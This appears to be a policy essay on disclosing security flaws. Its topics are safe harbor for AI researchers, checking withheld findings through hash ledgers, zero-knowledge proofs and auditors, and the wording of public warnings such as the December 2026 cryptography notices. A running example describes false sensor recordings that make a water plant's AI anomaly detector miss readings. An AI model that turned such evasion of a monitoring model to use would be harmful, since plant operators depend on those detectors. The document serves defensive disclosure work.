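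A vendor's promise usually covers only what its policy covers, and Piao and colleagues found that few AI vendors mention AI flaws in their policies. Some developers have separate channels for these reports. OpenAI runs a safety bug bounty for problems that pose real risks but don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* directs reports of jailbreaks to a different address. A researcher should check whether such a channel also promises legal protection, because a developer can invite reports without promising it.

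One company's promise cannot bind another, so someone testing the AI in a water plant may need permission from the utility, the equipment vendor and the developer of the underlying model. It is best to get all three permissions in writing before the test.

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examines ten bills, four of them now law, in seven US states. None creates an offense for researchers, but none protects them either. The bills could still hinder research indirectly, because developers that must guard against AI-assisted cyberattacks have another reason to make their models refuse security work, including authorized tests. Connecticut's law comes closest to solving this problem because it counts access as a cyberattack only if the person lacked permission. Developers therefore don't have to treat authorized tests as part of the danger they must plan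 for, though they may still refuse to help with them.

#### Vendors' objections

Vendors can reasonably object that a criminal who gets caught might claim to have been doing research. In infrastructure, even a well-meant test could trip a breaker or spoil a batch of treated water. Well-chosen conditions address much of these concerns. The joint guide lets vendors ban changes to systems, copying of data and attacks that interrupt service, and asks researchers to go no further than confirming that the flaw exists. For OT, the promise could cover tests on spare equipment or a simulation, and cover tests on a live system only with the operator's consent.

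A vendor that grants safe harbor can still negotiate the publication date without threatening to sue, so the objection that it loses control over timing is less persuasive. Companies may still want a lot of control. In its bug bounty, for example, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it has confirmed in writing that they may. Before accepting such terms, a researcher should agree with the company on a date after which they can publish if the confirmation hasn't come.

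## Letting outsiders check what is withheld

Anyone who withholds the details of a flaw asks others to trust their account of it. The finder may have exaggerated the flaw to get attention or misread a test. A vendor may say a repair is under way when nobody has started one. Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether either account is accurate.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them, so the company could describe only a few. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that withholding the rest made some of their claims hard to verify. Their main evidence of severity was that hired experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 sampled reports.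 The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected to basing a claim about thousands of flaws on so few manual reviews.

A sample of 198 is large enough to estimate a rate if it is representative, but who did the rating matters more. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck (2026) later compared the model's ratings with those of the software's maintainers for findings that had both, which nobody outside the company could have done in April. The model had rated 91.5% of these findings as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way.

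### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment fixes a document's content now so that others can check it later. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the word "hello" gives a code that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same code. A finder can publish the code today and the report in six months, and anyone can then hash the report and check that the result matches the published code.

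A hash doesn't hide something that people can guess. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw at one of forty water utilities, and the regulator publishes a hash of that utility's name. Anyone with a list of the forty could hash every name in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, the regulator can add a long random value to the name before hashing it, and keep that value secret until it reveals the name. A 256-bit random value has about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, which is too many to try, so outsiders can't check their guesses.

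Carlini and colleagues printed hashes of unpublished flaws and exploits in their April article. They promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They conceded in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about what the files contain and that the files "could be empty".

In May, Anthropic opened a public ledger of such hashes, which had 7,349 entries on November 2. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check one. Each hash covers a document in a fixed format that includes the affected project, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of the demonstration. When the company publishes a finding, a reader can download this document, hash it and compare the result with the ledger. The listed fields don't include a random value to make the document harder to guess, but an outsider would have to guess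 a long technical description word for word.

The dates are weaker evidence. Anthropic takes each "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. An outsider can therefore rely only on the date when someone independent first saved a copy of the hash. A finder who may need to prove a date should send the hash to a coordinator the same day.

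Someone could also abuse commitments by committing to ten contradictory predictions and later revealing only the one that came true. Keeping every hash on the list and accounting for each one guards against this. Anthropic keeps withdrawn entries, but if it withdrew one before publication, readers see only the hash, the date and the fact of the withdrawal, so they can count such entries but can't learn what was wrong with them.

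Much of the ledger's value has come from the readable information next to the hashes, which has exposed problems that the hashes alone would not have shown. Garrity found 202 fixed findings in the ledger when Anthropic's summary gave 421. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before the company reported them. In November, the company lowered three of its totals, mainly because many reported findings were duplicates of others.

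### Zero-knowledge proofs

Others can check a commitment only after its owner reveals the document. A zero-knowledge proof can convince them while the document stays secret.

Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball, and Ben, who is color-blind, thinks they are identical. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He shows them again, and Ana says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If she does get 20 in a row right, Ben has good reason to believe that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

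For a software flaw, the finder proves that a known program goes wrong when given a secret input. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) did this for three real programs. Its tool translates a program's code into a huge set of logical checks, which hold only if the secret input causes a certain kind of error. The aim was to help finders whose private reports are ignored by the vendor, by letting them prove the flaw to others without showing how to exploit it.

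| Program | Flaw | Steps the program ran | Time to prove | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, which converts images for a game console | Memory error | About 5,000 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, which processes video | Memory error | 79,000 | 1 hour 22 minutes | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | Leak of private data (the "Heartbleed" flaw) | 1.3 million | 36 hours 45 minutes | 460 GB |

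An ordinary processor runs 1.3 million steps in about a millisecond, so the proof took much longer than the failure itself. The researchers also used a 128-core server. All three flaws were already public, so the work showed that the method was feasible but did not test it in a real dispute.

Someone who checks such a proof still learns the class of flaw and an upper limit on the number of steps needed to trigger it. They don't learn whether the flaw matters in a real installation, because Cheesecloth imitates the operating system around the program. They also need the program's code, which makers of industrial equipment rarely hand out. The two sides exchange messages throughout, so the proof convinces the person taking part but not the public.

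### Google's withheld quantum circuits

Google provided the first prominent test of a zero-knowledge proof for a new, unpublished attack. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and much of the internet's traffic. A large enough quantum computer could break it with Shor's algorithm, known since 1994, but nobody has built one. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven announced on March 31, 2026 that such a computer could be about 20 times smaller than earlier estimates. It would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits.

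The full paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the quantum computer would break a key in 18 to 23 minutes, or in 9 to 12 if it did half the work beforehand. Google's team had published its methods for breaking RSA, another common cryptographic system. This time, after talking to the US government, it withheld the circuits, the detailed instructions for the computer.

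Babbush and colleagues argue that defenders need to know the resources an attack would require, so they can judge how urgently to replace their cryptography, but don't need the circuits for carrying it out. Replacing cryptography takes years, so an ordinary 90-day embargo would expire far too soon. They also worry that an estimate published without evidence could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies.

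#### How the proof worked

The proof covered one operation, adding two points on the elliptic curve, which accounts for most of the attack's cost. It had four steps:

1. Google published a SHA-256 hash of the secret circuit.
2. A public program used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test inputs, so that Google couldn't choose easy ones.
3. The program simulated the circuit on each input, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and the most expensive operations, called Toffoli gates.
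4. A zero-knowledge tool produced a short proof that the program had run correctly. Anyone could check this proof without seeing the circuit.

If the circuit gave wrong answers for more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. About 300 tests would normally be enough for 95% confidence. But Google could in theory have made trivial changes to a bad circuit, each giving a new set of tests, until one version passed by luck. With 9,024 tests, no realistic number of attempts would have produced a pass.

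The proof showed that one version of the circuit needs at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The whole attack repeats the addition 28 times, with some extra gates each time to look up values:

28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) ≈ 81 million.

This is below the 90 million that Google claimed. The proof doesn't cover the step from one addition to the whole attack, which relies on published methods. It also doesn't cover the figure of 500,000 physical qubits, which assumes hardware that nobody has yet built at that scale.

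Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* makes both points and adds a broader objection. Outsiders can verify only the claim that Google chose to prove, whereas a published circuit would let them look for mistakes and improvements anywhere in the work. The company still advised its clients to design new systems to resist quantum computers, because acting too early does much less harm than acting too late. This seems right, and it means that a proof can be useful without settling every doubt.

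#### The forged proof

In April, the security company Trail of Bits made a false proof that Google's verification software accepted. The company's *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes the result, a supposed circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. The circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates and broke a basic rule of quantum computing. The zero-knowledge mathematics worked as intended, but the program that tested the circuit contained mistakes, which Google corrected. Google's scientific claims were unaffected.

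Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs still require trust, but in software and the people who write it rather than in scientific experts. It found the mistakes because Google had published the testing program with good instructions. Anyone who offers a zero-knowledge proof should do the same and give specialists time to attack it before others rely on it.

#### The public reproduction

About two months after Google's announcement, Schrottenloher (2026), a researcher in France, published comparable circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. They need 1,192 qubits, compared with 1,175 for Google's, but slightly fewer Toffoli gates. He also released his code.

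By September others had gone further. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), which reports on an open contest, describes a circuit with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million Toffoli gates. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) presents another that needs about 45% less counted work than the upper limit Google published for its faster circuit. The paper cautions that Google's circuit may actually need less work than that limit.

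Craig Gidney, a co-author of Google's paper, had found the improvement about a year before the reproduction. He meant to publish it, but others objected, and the zero-knowledge proof was a compromise. According to *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), the team did not expect the secret to last the year. Four months before the announcement, the team had published a more efficient way to multiply in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Multiplication is also the part of the withheld circuits that uses the most resources, and Schrottenloher made the connection.

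Gidney gives three reasons why other secrets of this kind would fail too. Announcing a secret solution draws many more people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals or hostile governments also learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the solution. He concludes, "We should just publish openly".

#### What one case can show

Gidney's argument is persuasive for discoveries that anyone can repeat with public mathematics and a computer. Someone who announces that they are withholding such a discovery should probably plan for it to stay secret for months rather than years. Whether that is long enough depends on the repair. In the TarnWatch example, most utilities needed six weeks to apply the mitigation, so two months of secrecy would have given them enough time. Google plans to finish replacing its own vulnerable cryptography in 2029, so this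 secret ended about three years too soon.

But one case can't establish how long secrets usually last. Google's earlier paper had already revealed the main idea, so Schrottenloher might have succeeded just as quickly without the announcement. The field also had skilled researchers, who knew exactly what result they had to beat. Outsiders would have much less to work with if a weakness depended on one water plant's private data. Secrets that last are also less likely to become known, so the famous examples probably make secrets seem shorter-lived than they are.

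Withheld details may eventually have to come out, even if they can be kept secret. Trail of Bits notes that a zero-knowledge proof can show people that they should install a patch, but some defenders need the technical details to protect themselves. A proof is therefore a poor reason to cancel the review dates for withheld information.

### Inspection by people

An inspector who can see the withheld evidence can ask questions that nobody thought of when designing a proof. The main weakness is that everyone else has to trust the inspector.

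#### Independent auditors

By November 2, six outside security firms had tried to reproduce 6,376 of the flaws that Anthropic's models reported, and had confirmed 94% as real. This is good evidence that the models mostly find real bugs. But the 94% includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix, and Anthropic chose the firms. Another 3,225 findings went to maintainers without the same check. Maintainers can be stricter than the firms; Garrity cites curl, a common tool for transferring data, where one of five reported findings turned out to be a vulnerability.

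An infrastructure auditor may need a security clearance as well as technical skill. It matters at least as much who chooses the auditor and whether the auditor can publish a conclusion the vendor dislikes. The vendor can reasonably pay for the audit, but the regulator should choose the auditor. The contract can let the vendor ask the auditor to remove dangerous details, but not the verdict.

#### Regulators with full access

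A regulator can demand the model, the test records and the repair plan, and can order a repair if it is not satisfied. But full access is only useful if someone examines the evidence. FERC's staff, for example, left the secrecy requests for grid penalty notices unassessed for up to eight years. A regulator that accepts secret evidence should record who examined it, when, and what they concluded. Many regulators will also need to hire someone who can test an AI model.

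#### Closed peer review

Researchers can show the full evidence to a journal's reviewers in confidence, as Schwarz offered to do. Reviewers can judge whether a method is sound, but they often don't repeat the tests, and they can't inspect the plant.

The designers of the affected system can be better reviewers. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms. It shared the attack on one of them, HAWK, with HAWK's designers before publication, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. Designers know the system well and have good reason to look for mistakes in the attack, so their acceptance of it is strong evidence. By the same reasoning, a vendor's admission that its detector has a flaw is strong evidence, while its denial is weak evidence.

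### Counting the findings held back

Confirming that a flaw is real doesn't show whether anyone is fixing it. A regulator or company can publish how many findings it is withholding and how old they are, without describing any of them.

The figures need clear definitions. Anthropic's public summary of May 22 listed 1,596 "disclosed" flaws, and Anthropic knew of patches for 97 of them. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, pointed out that "disclosed" meant reported to maintainers, not made public. The patched share rose from about 6% in May to 12% in November, while the number of flaws with no known patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Either figure alone would mislead readers about progress.

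Ages make it possible to hold someone to a deadline. Because the ledger gave dates, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, could work out in June that 168 more findings would reach the 90-day limit within a month. A regulator of infrastructure AI could publish something as simple as this invented table:

| Time withheld | Findings | With a mitigation at most sites |
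|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 9 | 5 |
| 3 to 12 months | 6 | 6 |
| Over a year | 2 | 0 |

The total of 17 is not very informative by itself. Legislators and journalists can draw a good question from the last row, and an attacker learns almost nothing from it. The counts should cover a whole sector, because a count for a vendor with only one product would show attackers where to look. They include only the findings that someone has admitted to holding, so an auditor should periodically compare them with the full records.

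### Checking an AI flaw in a plant

A flaw in a plant's AI differs from Google's circuits because the model fails only some of the time and the vendor usually keeps the model private.

Occasional failure doesn't rule out a zero-knowledge proof, since Google's proof was itself a statistical claim about random tests. The difficulty is deciding what to test, because there is no agreed definition of a realistic false reading in a water plant, as there is for a point on an elliptic curve or the sum of two points. The definition chosen can change the failure rate enormously.

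A finder who can only query the model also can't produce this kind of proof, because it requires the model's internal numbers. The vendor has them, and might one day use a proof to show that a retrained model passes someone else's tests. Operators would still have to confirm that they are running the model that was tested, with the same settings.

For now, the best option is usually an independent tester with access to the model, supported by commitments, which cost almost nothing. For TarnWatch, it could work like this:

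1. The finder combines the recordings, detector settings and results with a random value, and sends a hash of them to the sector sharing group on the day of the report. The vendor adds a hash of the model file.
2. The water regulator chooses a tester who has no stake in the product. The vendor provides the model on a computer with no outside connection.
3. The tester repeats the finder's 200 false recordings, then creates new ones of the same general kind.
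4. The tester tells the public whether it confirmed the weakness and what it left untested, such as whether an attacker could reach the sensors. The failure rate goes to the vendor and regulator, and becomes public after the repair.
5. The regulator includes the flaw in its published count until the withheld details come out.

The new recordings are important because rerunning the old ones mainly checks the finder's arithmetic. In the first test, the detector missed 182 of 200 recordings, which is consistent with a true miss rate of roughly 86–94% for recordings of that kind. A miss rate of 88% on new recordings would support the finding, but a rate of 20% would suggest that the first set was unusual and the flaw is narrower than the finder thought.

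After the vendor retrains the model, the same tester can repeat the tests and publish a hash of the approved file, so that each utility can check that it has installed the version that passed. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the utility never sees the file and can't check it, so the tester has to repeat the tests on a schedule, and the vendor should have to announce every change.

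## Wording a public warning when the method stays secret

An independent tester can check withheld evidence, but most people see only the public warning and have to decide what to do based on its wording. In December 2026 the US government and several AI companies had to write such a warning after Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

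Although AI found these flaws and they are not in AI itself, the case is relevant because the companies faced the same choice about what to publish, on the largest scale. They wanted almost everyone who runs a computer network to act, without showing attackers how the weaknesses work.

### From November 30 to December 5

On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several new "post-quantum" standards, which should resist future quantum computers. Two weeks earlier, it had shown the results to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), outside cryptographers who advise on how to disclose a break. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day as the results, explained that the main attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks,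 and advised people to keep moving to the new standards.

On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA) told those who own, run or supply the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a press release quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), the agency described recent discoveries by AI companies, alongside quantum computing, as "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the faster move.

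The agencies did not name the algorithms, and at first it was unclear whether they meant Anthropic's lattice papers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography, told Newsweek that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

In a short statement, NIST (2026), the agency that sets civilian cryptography standards, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organizations to adopt them faster, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). But its assurance seemed to cover only the published lattice research.

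Others guessed at what the notices left out. Soghoian reports that the head of Cloudflare, which the government or the labs had briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography had problems. A former NSA official replied that people were reading too much into the notices. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. The official wording was only part of the cause, because rumors were also circulating that AI was about to solve a famous problem related to encryption.

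On Saturday, December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement, and the White House shared it. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 but had lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

### What the companies disclosed and withheld

The text that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI agreed on is only five paragraphs long. This table sorts its contents:

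| Subject | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses | They exist, they are in the underlying mathematics, and the two companies made their discoveries separately | The algorithms and the methods |
| Severity | No immediate threat to the public | Whether anyone could carry out an attack today, and at what cost |
| What is unaffected | NIST's post-quantum standards | Which of the older systems are still sound |
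| What to do | Follow the NSA's steps | Nothing, but there is no separate advice for different readers |
| Timing | Both companies will move their own systems in the first half of 2027, and critical ones sooner | The exact dates of discovery, and when more information will come |

The companies also ended several days of confusion by saying that the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. Because the weaknesses are mathematical, users have to replace the algorithm rather than patch its code.

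The companies' own migration date is perhaps the most informative detail, because it shows outsiders how people who have seen the withheld evidence are responding. The companies had planned to finish several years from now, and moving the date to mid-2027 costs money. By comparison, a June executive order gave federal agencies until 2035, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. The companies' new date is still weak evidence of severity, since an AI company also benefits from looking careful and can change its software much faster than a water utility can.

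Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat. The public then had statements from two governments but still no evidence to examine.

### Why Anthropic published openly in July

In July 2026 Anthropic had published two other attacks in full. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both.

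One attack was on HAWK, a digital signature method that NIST was considering as a future standard. It roughly halved HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, recovering a key took 2³⁸ steps instead of the expected 2⁶⁴, about 67 million times fewer. Larger keys remained impractical to attack. The other attack was on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, but an attacker would first have to get the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which nobody could do.

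Anthropic warned HAWK's designers in June, and it gave the US government and industry partners advance copies of the papers. It released the papers on July 28 with working code for the HAWK attack. No product in use had to change. In Swire's model, publication helped defenders a lot and attackers little, because NIST's competition exists to find such weaknesses before anyone depends on the algorithm.

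The lattice papers are a harder case because they concern standards that organizations have begun to adopt. Anthropic still published them, after outside review, because the attack was far from practical. The company therefore seems to decide based on whether an attack could threaten real systems, rather than whether anyone uses the algorithm. In July it had asked how researchers should respond if a model broke cryptography that people rely on, and called for academia, government and industry to help answer that question. The confusion in December suggests that these groups had not yet agreed on an answer.

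### Arguments for the December choice

In cases like Google's quantum circuits, an ordinary embargo would end long before people could replace the affected cryptography. An early warning that withholds the method still helps. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can, so an organization that replaces its cryptography sooner has less data at risk.

Defenders also have less need than usual to know which algorithm is affected, because the post-quantum standards replace both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out that the steps are the same however urgent the discovery makes them. This argument is weaker for equipment that can't be upgraded yet. The NSA suggested longer RSA keys as a possible stopgap, and an operator choosing a stopgap would want to know whether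 the problem is in RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports careful disclosure, particularly when people need time to assess a discovery and protect themselves. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes this from slowing down research. She argues that rivals can make similar discoveries and that cryptography became strong through decades of open study and attempts to break it. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field.

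Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement. Her argument is a good defense of testing models for this ability, but it does not show how much to publish afterward. Open study also requires other cryptographers to see the results eventually.

### Arguments against it

The main complaint is that outsiders could not judge how serious the discoveries were. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, notes that neither the companies nor the government explained whether the discoveries break the algorithms or only weaken the assumptions behind them. A bank might reasonably spend the next month on the problem if the algorithms are broken, but spread the work over the next few years if only the assumptions are weaker.

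The people best able to explain the difference were mostly silent. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have promised secrecy and could lose access to further information if they speak. He worries that frightened organizations will take down important systems by rushing their upgrades. He would brief more cryptographers, let them talk, and have NIST speak for the government instead of the NSA, which many in the field distrust.

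Withholding the algorithm's name may also have achieved little. Few public-key algorithms are in wide use, so an attacker can try them all. The NSA's guidance also listed cryptographic methods to find and remove, and Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the list that the discovery might concern a common type of elliptic curve. Nobody has officially confirmed this, and the NSA did not say that the listed methods were broken. Confirming the name would help attackers concentrate their effort, so there was some reason to withhold it, but probably less than there was to withhold the method of attack.

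Soghoian cites a December 6 Reuters report that the NSA has already shut down the companies' AI cryptography research. The agency has also proposed requiring security clearances for future work and getting a "first look" at the findings. Goldwasser opposes such restrictions on the research itself.

On balance, the companies could easily justify withholding the method, but not withholding every indication of severity. In July, Anthropic had given the cost of each attack. In December, the companies could perhaps have said whether an attack would work on existing computers and roughly what it would cost, or offered a zero-knowledge proof, as Google did for its quantum circuits. A cost estimate might have revealed which algorithm was involved, but in that case the companies could at least have given that as the reason for their silence.

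### Rules for an infrastructure notice

A utility warning the public about a flaw in its AI will have a smaller audience but face most of the same problems. The wording rules below assume that the finder and vendor have already decided which details to publish, restrict or withhold.

#### Agree on one message

A threat can be significant without being immediate, so the two notices of December 2 did not strictly contradict each other. But readers had to work that out themselves, and The Rupture Brief notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the notices. On December 5 the two companies published the same text, apart from the order of their names.

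The finder, vendor, regulator and sector sharing group should agree on the main sentences before anyone publishes. Each can then add advice for its own audience. One of them should keep the official copy, and the others should link to it. If there was another recent announcement about a similar product, they should explain in the notice whether the two announcements are related.

The agreed words also need a single meaning. "No immediate and widespread threat" could describe a threat that is immediate but narrow, or one that is widespread but years away. Two sentences would be clearer, one about how soon an attack could happen and one about how many sites it could reach.

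#### State who is and is not affected

CIRG's review of the lattice papers is a good model. It sorts standards by whether the attack concerns them, and attacks by whether they need a quantum computer, so a bank's engineer could find the right category in a minute.

An infrastructure notice can do this with product names and version numbers. It should list a product as unaffected only if someone has tested it, and list the others as untested. For TarnWatch, the vendor might write that version 3.8 passed the same tests and that nobody has yet tested the mobile version.

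#### Give each reader something to do

The NSA addressed its advice mainly to the government's most sensitive networks, but its press release also mentioned critical infrastructure and nearly all modern technology. A hospital or water utility could not easily tell whether the advice to act "immediately" applied to it.

The word "immediately" also caused trouble for the warning's intended readers. R Street Institute notes that the NSA's six steps begin with an inventory of an organization's cryptography and could take months or years to complete. It warns that "immediately begin" and "immediately finish" are very different instructions, and that trying to finish at once would cause outages. It also reports that only 16 post-quantum products had the required federal certification in September, so some readers could not have bought what they needed.

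A notice should therefore give an action that its reader can actually take, with a date for starting and another for finishing. This is how it might look for TarnWatch:

| Reader | Action |
|---|---|
| A utility with versions 4.0 to 4.2 | Start comparing readings with a second instrument today. Set fixed limits in the controller within six weeks. Keep the detector on. |
| A utility with a similar product | Ask the vendor this month whether it has tested for the same weakness. |
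| A contractor who maintains the detector | Don't change its settings without the utility's written approval. |
| A resident | You don't need to do anything now. Your utility will contact you if that changes. |

The line for residents is worth including even though they don't need to do anything. Without it, some people will assume their tap water is unsafe and start buying bottled water.

#### Explain what is missing

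Anthropic and OpenAI said they were withholding their methods and exact timelines. They did not say that they were also withholding the names of the algorithms, and they gave no specific reason for any of the omissions. Readers could not tell whether a missing fact was secret, unknown or unimportant.

A notice should give a reason for each omission, as SB 53 requires for redacted documents. It should also distinguish what is known but withheld for now from what is unknown. In the TarnWatch example, the vendor knows the type of false reading but is withholding it, while nobody yet knows whether other vendors' detectors share the weakness.

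#### Promise the next update

NIST said it would "soon" publish a faster timetable for retiring older cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for saying more. People who don't know when they will learn more have little reason to wait and are more likely to act on a rumor.

A notice should end with the date and place of the next update, such as "We will post an update on this page on June 1, even if nothing has changed." It should also name the events that would prompt an earlier update, above all an attack. The writer should keep to the date, because readers will take a missed update as bad news.

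#### Correct errors openly

A warning written quickly will sometimes contain mistakes. Small ones need only a dated note, like the one Anthropic added to its July article when it changed an academic's affiliation. Soghoian lists each addition and its date at the top of his post, where returning readers will see them.

An error that could change what an operator does needs a new message to everyone who received the original, since many will never look at the page again. The correction should give the old statement, the new one and what to do about the difference:

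> Correction, May 6: TarnWatch version 3.9 can also miss false readings. Our first notice listed only versions 4.0 to 4.2. If you use 3.9, start comparing readings with a second instrument today. If you use 4.0 to 4.2, our advice has not changed.

Sometimes fully explaining an error in a notice would reveal a withheld detail. The writer should still correct the advice at once and say that part of the explanation has to wait. A first notice that overstated the danger needs correcting just as promptly, because a utility may be paying staff to work around a problem it doesn't have.
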